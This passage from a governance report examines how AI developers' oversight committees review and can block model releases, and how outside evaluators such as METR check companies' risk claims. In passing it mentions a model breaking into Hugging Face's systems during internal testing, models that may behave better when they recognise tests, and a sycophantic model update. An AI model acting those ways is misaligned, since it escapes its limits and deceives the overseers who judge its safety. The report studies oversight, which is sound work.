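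That is a good rule for telling users about changes, but a committee that fully reviewed every change would have little time for anything else. It should define which changes matter by what they affect. It should review new reward signals, new training data, weaker safeguards and access to new tools. It should also review changes to the system prompt, which involve no training and would fall outside a remit limited to "new models". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the sycophantic update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

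### A remit limited to catastrophic risk

Some oversight bodies review only the risk of very severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example, because the *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on what OpenAI calls "a limited number of AI capabilities". The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar focus and estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. Data use is not one of these risk areas, so it comes up only when it affects one of them.

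The table shows how five decisions would fare at an invented developer whose committee had such a remit.

| Decision | Does it reach the committee? | Who deals with it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous virology papers from the training data | Yes, because it affects a weapons risk | |
| Training on customers' private conversations | No | Privacy and legal staff |
| Buying a dataset whose copyright status is unclear | No | Legal and purchasing staff |
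| Rewarding the model for high user ratings | No | The research team that proposed it |
| Giving a contractor access to stored conversations | No, unless it also puts the weights at risk | Security and privacy staff |

These people may do their jobs well, but they answer different questions. A privacy lawyer can establish that users agreed to let the company use their ratings, but nobody has asked the lawyer whether a model trained on those ratings will start to flatter people. The researchers who could answer that are also the ones who want to make the change.

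Other processes can cover what a narrow committee leaves out. OpenAI has a separate launch process for general behaviour, which it changed after the GPT-4o update. It also says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A company's disclosure should show that each matter outside the committee's remit has a named owner who can raise an objection. If the company describes only its catastrophic risk committee, a reader can't tell who reviews its data.

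### Broad or narrow?

The best argument for a narrow remit is that it produces better reviews of the worst risks. Judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon takes specialist knowledge, and a committee that discusses copyright all morning may not reach that question until its members are tired. A narrow committee can also be small, meet at short notice and use thresholds it set in advance. Questions about personality or fairness seldom have clear thresholds, so they can take a lot of time.

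A broad remit works better when a problem crosses departments. In the GPT-4o case, a new use of data altered the training objective, which altered the model's behaviour. Specialists who each reviewed only their own part could easily have approved the change. A broad committee also avoids arguments about whose job something is, which matters most for new problems because nobody has been assigned to them yet.

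A company with one main line of models can manage the workload. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release every 110 days. At that rate, the first eight matters produce about 27 papers a year, or roughly one per meeting for a committee that meets every two weeks. A company with three such lines would have about 80 papers, before counting updates, and members would probably stop reading them carefully.

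For most developers, the better choice is a broad remit with different levels of scrutiny. The committee should hear about all nine matters and examine in depth those where a mistake could be severe or impossible to reverse. It can leave routine data and behaviour decisions to named specialists, provided that they report exceptions and any committee member can call a decision in for a full review. Without that right, the committee could lose track of the specialists' work and stop overseeing part of its remit.

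An oversight body's priorities should depend on the company. A firm that makes small models for sorting insurance claims has little reason to spend much of its meeting time on biological weapons. Its greatest risks are likely to involve customers' data and unfair decisions, which a remit copied from a frontier developer's safety framework would leave out.

### A worked remit

Tarnbrook is a fictional developer that trains one family of general-purpose models and offers them through an app and to businesses. The left column of the table contains its committee's full remit. The right column compares each line with the definition and notes for the index's oversight indicator.

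| Tarnbrook's remit | Check against the index |
|---|---|
| **Body.** The Model Review Committee is a standing committee. It reviews decisions about every model that Tarnbrook trains, including models for staff only. | Meets the call for a formal body and begins to describe its scope. |
| **Members and meetings.** The members are the heads of research, security, privacy and legal, and two outside experts. They meet every two weeks, or within two working days if a matter is urgent. | Meets "regularly". The notes set no rules on membership or independence. |
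| **Objectives.** Before training, and before any change to the rewards, the committee reviews the intended behaviour alongside the reward signals and their weights. | Covers model objectives in both senses. This is a design decision. |
| **Data.** Before Tarnbrook uses a new source, or uses existing data for a new purpose, the committee reviews its rights to the data, any sensitive content and the notice to users. Users' conversations and ratings count as data. | Covers data usage in both senses. |
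| **Training.** Before each major run, and at checkpoints in the training plan, the committee reviews expected capabilities, safeguards and stopping conditions. | A design decision. The notes do not list it separately. |
| **Capabilities and mitigations.** The committee reviews dangerous capability results and, in a separate paper, evidence that the safeguards work. | Covers risk mitigation. Because the committee also reviews decisions, its role goes beyond external risk evaluation. |
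| **Security.** Before training, and every six months, the committee reviews access to the weights and tests of containment. | Fits under risk mitigation, though the notes do not mention it. |
| **Staff use.** Before a model leaves the sandbox, the committee reviews what it can reach and how staff will monitor it. Each approval lasts 60 days. | Not required. The notes do not cover internal deployment. |
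| **Release.** The committee reviews every release before launch, with all unresolved objections from testers and the launch team's answers. | Meets the definition's "prior to deployment" and covers deployment decisions. |
| **Later changes.** Teams report changes to rewards, data, system prompts, tools and safeguards before launch. Two members choose a full review, a short review or an entry in the log. | Goes further than the notes, which do not mention updates. |
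| **Outcome.** The committee sends its advice and reasons to the chief executive, and any objection to the board. | Not required. The index's own example is also advisory. |
| **Exclusions.** The committee does not review prices, individual complaints or research that involves no model training. | Not required, but it makes the scope clearer. |

Tarnbrook would earn the point by publishing far less than this, but readers would learn more about data and objectives from the lines on them than from any of the seven answers that scored in 2025.

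The remit always uses "reviews", never "may review", so a missed review is easy to identify. If Tarnbrook became a large frontier developer under SB 53, it would need to decide which lines to include in its legally required framework. Including the whole remit could make a skipped data review a violation, even if the data had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Tarnbrook could instead put the lines on catastrophic risk in the framework and publish the full remit separately, clearly stating which document each line belongs to.

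## Testing whether the body can stop a release

Tarnbrook's remit lists everything its committee reviews, but the committee only gives advice, and the chief executive could launch a model regardless of it. To judge whether an oversight body can stop a release, a reader has to know whom its members depend on, what information they have, and what happens when the company disagrees with them. The answers may be spread across a safety framework, a board charter and a legal agreement, which don't always match.

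### Six tests

| Test | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the members? | Someone with no stake in the launch, for a fixed term | The executive whose decisions they review |
| Do the members also own the product? | Most have no launch targets to meet | The head of research or product has the deciding vote |
| What do they see, and when? | Full results and staff objections, while the plan can still change | The launch team's summary, the day before |
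| Do they advise or block? | No launch without their written approval | They "provide input" |
| Who can override them? | A named body under less commercial pressure | Any senior executive, or the documents leave it open |
| Does the company record and publish overrides? | Written reasons that the board sees, and a public count | No trace outside the meeting |

The fourth test needs care because blocking power comes in two forms. Under an approval right, a model can't launch until the body agrees. Under a power to halt, the model launches unless the body steps in, which part-time members may fail to do if they don't know that a launch is due.

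A bad result on one test can cancel a good result on another. A veto gives a body little power if the chief executive can replace the people who hold it. An advisory board, as IBM's appears to be, can still have real influence if the company must answer its objections in writing.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the people it advises. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and leadership decides whom to reappoint, so a member who objects to a launch could be gone within a year without being dismissed. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and so can settle a split in favour of launching. The membership rules do not exclude people who run research or product teams.

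The group has more control over its evidence, because it can ask for deeper tests and outside experts' opinions. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides rather than the launch team. But somebody still has to notice the doubt and bring the case to the group.

The group's role in the release itself is only advisory. Leadership makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and can act without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's terms. The group's recommendations are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm, which favours a limited launch over a long delay.

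OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but not leadership's reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They could discover an override by comparing the recommendation with what the company launched. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning, but it can redact or summarise that reasoning and doesn't promise to disclose any objection from the group.

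A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is relevant to what the advisory group sees. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team and divided its work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, different people lead the work on different risks. Their reports on each risk may be excellent, but Jain or the advisory group still has to spot problems that involve several risks.

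OpenAI has also announced an advisory body called the Frontier Risk Council. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described it as a way for experienced cyber defenders to work closely with the company's teams. Nothing in that description gives the council a say over releases.

### The committee that can halt a launch

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has the power to block a release. In October 2025 the company reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the corporation and alone can appoint its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change after securing commitments on safety.

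The committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets it require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch.

The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode. That interpretation determines whether the committee must approve every frontier release or only those that management decides raise a safety issue.

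The most drastic step the memorandum names is halting a release. It doesn't mention stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from staff use, although the committee oversees safety practices in development as well as deployment. It matters whether the committee can stop work during internal testing, because the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was in an internal test. The unpublished contract may specify whether the committee has that power.

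These powers are harder to remove than those of an ordinary internal committee. The foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court has jurisdiction over disputes.

When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this rule among its conditions. The California text applies the rule to the company's board and committee members. A chief executive who rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice is acting as an executive, and the text doesn't clearly extend the rule to that decision. Not For Private Gain reads the rule as a limit on the company's safety decisions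 in general.

### Is the committee independent, and does it act?

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety and security. What Kolter learns this way depends on what management tells the directors. The committee can also require reports from leadership, but it has to know what to ask for.

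The foundation and the company are less separate than this structure suggests. Not For Private Gain reports that, as of September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director not also on the company's board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both boards. The agreements required a second foundation-only director by late October 2026. OpenAI had not named one by September, but readers can check whether it has since.

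The same report found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee consists of a few part-time directors, who may miss a great deal when they read long technical reports. But the memorandum requires the company to give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about what is reasonable, so a lack of staff would be partly the directors' own choice.

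Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no pushback. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data "prior to final review". That phrase suggests models normally reach the committee before release, as they would under an approval right. Kolter has an interest in presenting the committee as effective, and his testimony lacked important details about when and why it stepped in. Still, sworn testimony about actual delays is better evidence than a charter.

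### Which OpenAI document counts

OpenAI's published rules have not kept up with its structure. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which still appears to be the latest version, predates the restructuring. It treats the Safety and Security Committee as part of a single OpenAI board and doesn't mention the committee's own power to halt a release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in preparation, and in late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its safety cases.

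That text sets out no specific safeguards for models at OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level, and placed Astra there in September 2026. Without a published list of required safeguards, leadership can more easily treat a reviewer's objection as a matter of opinion.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, contains little about who decides on a release. For "additional detail", OpenAI refers readers to the decision process in the *Preparedness Framework*. It is unclear whether a court would treat that process as part of the binding document. Even if it did, OpenAI could launch against the Safety Advisory Group's advice without breaking the process, because leadership may reject the advice or act without it.

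For EU purposes, the same document assigns oversight of systemic risk to the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. It names no chief risk officer or head of internal audit. But it is only the public summary of OpenAI's EU framework, so the AI Office may have a fuller account.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the company's main safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally decide together whether to proceed, so the officer does more than advise. The officer is also an employee and may have helped to build the model. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also its chief science officer. Someone in that position understands the models and has enough standing to argue with the chief executive. But under the structure suggested in the EU code, different executives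 would monitor risk and run research.

The officer reports to the board every quarter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the product, since its members have no financial stake in the company. Directors appointed by the trust have been a majority of Anthropic's board since Vas Narasimhan joined in April 2026. That gives the trust a strong influence over the company's direction, but choosing directors is a slow way to affect an imminent launch.

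The board and the trust must also approve a decision that depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, but it is unclear whether either can veto anything else. This description is based on the 2026 index's evidence on version 3.2 of the policy, so anyone relying on it should first check version 3.4.

### Google DeepMind's councils and Meta's executives

Google DeepMind wrote in April 2025 that its chief operating officer co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council and that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led its AGI Safety Council. Both are senior enough to raise concerns with the chief executive, but they also help run the laboratory whose models are under review.

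Google's framework requires an "appropriate governance function" to approve the response plan for a dangerous model. That approval may amount to the power to block a release, but the framework doesn't identify who holds it. Google may want to be able to reorganise its committees without rewriting a public document. It could still do so if the framework named the level of seniority at which the decision is made and the person or body that hears an appeal.

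At Meta, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the release decision. The Chief AI Officer leads the development of Meta's models, so they would be judging their own organisation's work. The director's job sounds more independent, but an outside reader can't tell which of the two will decide on a particular model.

Meta's Oversight Board does well on several of the tests, but it rules on content and has no vote on model releases.

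### One dispute at four companies

Suppose each company has finished a fictional model, Heron, that is capable enough for the company's framework to apply. The company's safety reviewers find that testers can get past the model's safeguards against cyberattacks in 3% of attempts, and they ask for four more weeks. The product team wants to launch on Tuesday because a rival is launching on Thursday.

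At OpenAI, the dispute could go through four steps:

1. The Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and finds the safeguards insufficient. It recommends four more weeks of work or a launch limited to vetted customers. If its members disagree, the chair decides.
2. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the decision. A full launch on Tuesday would be awkward, because the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk at this level of capability. Leadership would have to conclude, against its advisers, that the safeguards were good enough.
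3. The Safety and Security Committee can still halt the release. It may not consider the sales that OpenAI would lose to the rival. The case reaches the committee automatically only if the unpublished contract covers it. Otherwise, the committee has to hear of the objection and choose to act.
4. If the committee does nothing and its approval is not required, Heron launches. The California memorandum contains no duty to tell the attorney general about the override.

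The committee therefore decides the dispute if the case reaches it before Tuesday; otherwise, the chief executive does. OpenAI's newer reviews between stages might reveal the problem earlier, before staff begin using the model.

Anthropic's reviewers would take their objection to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally decides with the chief executive. If the officer agrees with the reviewers and the chief executive doesn't, a rule that both must approve would delay Heron's launch. The description in the index's evidence doesn't establish that there is such a rule. If both want to launch, the objection fails unless the case goes higher.

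Whether the dispute goes higher depends on the argument for launching. The product team might argue that delay would achieve little because the rival's model poses the same danger. If the decision relied heavily on this argument, the board and the trust would have to approve it. If the team argued only that Anthropic would lose customers, that rule would not apply, and the dispute could end with the two executives. The directors might then learn of it in the officer's next quarterly report, after Heron had been public for weeks. This gives the team a reason to avoid the argument that would require the board's approval.

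Google DeepMind's reviewers could prevail over the product team when the response plan went for approval. If the Responsibility and Safety Council handled the plan, it could refuse approval until the safeguards improved. If the "appropriate governance function" were an executive responsible for the launch, the product team would probably prevail. An outsider can't tell who would decide, or whether the losing side could appeal.

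Meta's process is the shortest. One of the two named executives could ask for more testing, as the reviewers want. If that executive approved Heron instead, the published process describes no way to appeal to the board. The Oversight Board could not review the launch, though it might later rule on a Facebook post written with Heron.

### The Deployment Safety Board

A company can bypass a review body without overriding it, as Microsoft allegedly did with the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. The board was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained a version of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo also alleged that the board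 did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the tests.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied the claim, telling the newspaper that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected this, saying Microsoft had investigated further and found that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He acknowledged that the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

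The main allegation was therefore right. Users in India received output from an unreleased model before the joint board had reviewed it. Microsoft's correction does not establish who decided to skip the review, or whether anyone realised such a small test required one. A company could make the same mistake today if its rules cover "releases" and its engineers consider a trial on a few users an experiment. A remit should specify that any exposure to outside users counts as a release.

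OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety practices of OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", which do not include partners such as Microsoft. The committee may be able to stop OpenAI from handing over a model, but once a partner has it, the committee's influence depends on the terms of the partnership. A developer that shares unreleased models should require its partners, by contract, to get the same approval before testing the models on users.

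### Should executives be able to override their advisers?

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index recommends that OpenAI "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group." One reason to do this is that an executive responsible for revenue will feel the most pressure to override a safety objection when a delay would be most expensive. Whether a safeguard works is also largely a technical question, and the chief executive is unlikely to know more about it than the specialists who tested it.

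OpenAI's framework reflects the opposing view, that executives must make the decision because they are accountable for the company. A release involves more than the risk that the advisers assess. For example, delaying a model that finds software flaws may delay repairs to hospital systems. Advisers who can block a release but are not accountable for the consequences of delay may become too cautious, and a chief executive could blame them for any decision that turned out badly. The UAE's banking standards offer some support for this view because they leave unresolved disagreements to senior management.

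Each position has a weakness at OpenAI. If the company removed the override and changed nothing else, the veto would belong to people whom the chief executive appoints for one-year terms, or to the chair alone when the group was divided. The institute's recommendation would not have much effect without new appointment rules.

The executives' case depends on accountability, but OpenAI doesn't promise to record why leadership rejected a recommendation, and directors can hardly hold an executive accountable for an override they never hear about.

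A compromise would let executives override an objection, but only in writing and with an appeal to the board before launch. The table compares the three approaches in five situations.

| Situation | Advisers have a veto | Executives decide | Recorded override with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advisers are right, and a rival is about to launch | The launch waits | The launch may well go ahead | The board can stop it |
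| The advisers are too cautious | The launch waits, perhaps for weeks | The launch goes ahead | The launch goes ahead after a short hold |
| An urgent update would reduce a risk, but the advisers are split | Users may wait for the fix | The fix goes out | The fix needs an emergency exception |
| Leadership has appointed compliant advisers | Nobody objects | Nobody objects | Nobody objects, so there is no appeal |
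| Nobody tells the advisers about the launch | Nobody uses the veto | The launch goes ahead | There is no appeal |

The middle course is the best of the three when advisers and executives honestly disagree. Directors, who are less involved in the launch, get the final word and see both sides of the argument in writing. It doesn't help when the advisers defer to executives or don't know about the launch. Those problems need separate remedies, such as letting the board appoint some of the advisers and building the release system so that engineers can't switch on a model without a recorded approval.

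OpenAI already records its advisers' reasoning, and a board committee can halt a release. Its published rules don't require leadership to explain why it overrode the advisers, automatically send their objection to the committee, or delay the launch while the committee considers it. Adding those three requirements would be a much smaller change than giving the advisers a veto.

Tarnbrook could replace the "Outcome" line in its remit with this clause:

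> If the committee objects to a release, the release waits. The chief executive may override the objection by sending it, with written reasons for the override, to the board's safety committee. The release may then proceed after five working days unless the safety committee stops it or extends the hold. Directors who work for Tarnbrook do not vote. An update that reduces a risk to users may go out at once, and the safety committee reviews it within five working days. Tarnbrook records every objection and override, and publishes the number of each once a year.

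The hold would not delay Tarnbrook much. Five working days are usually one calendar week, and Tarnbrook has one major release every 110 days, so even an override at every release would add only about 23 days of waiting a year. The delay would be longer only if the directors thought the objection deserved it.

The larger burden falls on directors, who would have to understand a technical dispute within a week. Without their own staff or an outside expert on call, they would probably defer to the chief executive. They would also need the nerve to use their power. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Delaying one model is a much milder step, and Kolter's testimony suggests that a board committee can take it without a crisis.

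Publishing the numbers could also change how people behave. Reviewers might object more often to protect themselves, or executives might press them to withdraw objections before they are counted. Tarnbrook could reduce the second problem by recording each objection as soon as a reviewer makes it, and marking it as withdrawn, rather than deleting it, if the reviewer later withdraws it. Even then, a year with no overrides could mean either that the chief executive accepted every objection or that reviewers had stopped objecting.

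## Checking a company's account against outside evidence

Tarnbrook's yearly count of objections and overrides would still be the company's own account. To find out whether an oversight body works, an outside reader needs evidence that the company didn't write or that is specific enough for someone to contradict. The table ranks five kinds of evidence, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | Example |
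|---|---|---|---|
| Published decisions and dissents | That the body ruled on a particular case, and who disagreed | Very rare at AI developers | The nine resignations from Axon's board |
| Outside reviewers with access | Whether the internal evidence supports the company's conclusion | The company sets the scope and can redact | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
| Staff reports | That a review was skipped or a warning ignored | One person may know only part of the story | The Bing tests in India |
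| Legal filings and testimony | Binding terms, and particular facts under oath | Lawyers choose the questions | Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models |
| The company's own word | What the company is prepared to state publicly | The company has an interest in looking careful | Charters and answers to a transparency index |

The ranking reflects how closely the evidence concerns a real decision and how much the company controls that evidence, but it is only a default. For example, sworn testimony from a named director deserves more weight than an anonymous remark to a reporter, and a reviewer who saw one document may know less than an engineer who was present for the decision.

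### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report on the risks from its models. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

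METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

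An internal committee could have read the same report and correctly agreed that the risk was low, but its approval would have depended on a fact that changes with each more capable model. A committee should therefore record its reasons for accepting a conclusion, as well as the conclusion, so that it knows when to reconsider.

A committee can also ask whether a company's separate pieces of evidence share a blind spot, without repeating any of the tests. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims are more cautious, each describing it as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the company's training processes, or its alignment tests. Together they can support the stronger claim, but only if the evidence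 behind them doesn't all miss the same problems. Suppose four checks each have a 20% chance of missing a problem. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If one cause defeats all four, the chance is still 20%. One possible common cause is that a model recognises tests and behaves better during them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that this may be more common than it believes.

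### More access, less for the public to see

METR worked with Anthropic on different terms in the autumn of 2026, and the terms affect how much each result is worth.

| Published | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
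| October 20 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions |
| November 5 | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In September, under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model's release. Anthropic included METR's text in its own documentation for the model. By November METR knew far more, but its reasoning was harder for readers to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible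 interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

The extra access led to a disagreement that the public would otherwise have missed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the danger is serious, so the disagreement matters even if the models were safe. If an internal oversight body hears only the company's own judgement on a threshold, it has no reason to discuss whether that judgement was a close call.

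There are also limits to what reviewers can currently verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because it learned to pass them in training. This is a strong reason not to treat an outside review as a certificate of safety. It applies much less to governance, because a reviewer can use existing methods to establish whether a committee met, what it read and whether anyone objected.

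### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but is employed by somebody else. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outsiders who test only the finished model come too late for harms during internal deployment, as does a committee that meets only before launch. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo Research tests models for deception and sells its expertise as an evaluator, so it has an interest here, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its point about timing.

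Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-person team has company hardware and a workspace. Its access to tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

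OpenAI followed a month later with four pilots, whose terms differ by assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them. The table compares these with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
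| Access | Nearly that of the company's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; OpenAI can request a delay | One report; OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
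| Right to explain how redactions affected the conclusions | Yes, under the November terms | Yes | Yes |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than the redactions. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were still internal. The public may therefore learn least about models while they are internal, when outside evidence is most needed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so at least the directors should see them.

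Access to staff is the other big difference from ordinary employment. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, unless it brings the company in first. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. So if an employee told Apollo that a committee never saw a test result, Apollo could follow that up, but it would need a document or the company's agreement before publishing it.

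Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

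These pilots are voluntary and give outsiders material they didn't have before, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Unlike the others, Goodfire's pilot is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its analysis of the insides of models to make safety improvements. That may be very useful to OpenAI, but it gives the public less of a check on the company.

### The minimum conditions

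OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, though there have been proposals. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, issued AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations in general. On September 18, 2026, the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 200 signatures, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

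Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, and will list the access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This would let a reader see which conditions the pilot met, instead of relying on either party's description of it as "deep" or "limited". A comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI would need the same account from METR, because METR's broader access does not by itself show that its terms meet every condition. The forum's members know what evaluators need, but they are setting the rules for their own trade, and a company or regulator might reasonably want a say.

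METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the "employee-equivalent access" that Apollo called for in September. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access from OpenAI in return for the right to explain its limits publicly.

Payment is a separate problem. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so Accenture will have a lot to lose if the relationship ends badly. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

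### Why evaluators need an internal body

An outside evaluator can tell a company that a safeguard is weak, but none of the published terms lets the evaluator stop a training run or a release. Someone inside the company with the authority to act on the finding therefore has to receive it. At OpenAI that could be the Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The findings would give the committee's directors evidence that management didn't prepare.

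The pilots are too short and too narrow to take over the committee's job. Transluce's pilot will end after six weeks, long before the next few models are ready. OpenAI's announced scopes cover models, training, tests and monitoring, but not whether its review bodies do their work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a wider role in which evaluators would follow decisions about how models are built and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator in that role could test the internal body directly by picking a release and asking for the minutes.

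A company might also rely too heavily on its evaluators, as teams may on an ethics board. Anthropic writes that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability", and Transluce warns that such assessments "cannot supplant" other oversight. If an evaluator misses a danger, the company is still responsible for the decision it made on that advice.

### Does OpenAI's nonprofit use its powers?

The OpenAI Foundation's committee has the formal power to halt a release. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a campaign that considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public, tried to find out whether the foundation uses such powers. It reviewed 20 commitments the company had made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

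| Campaign's rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
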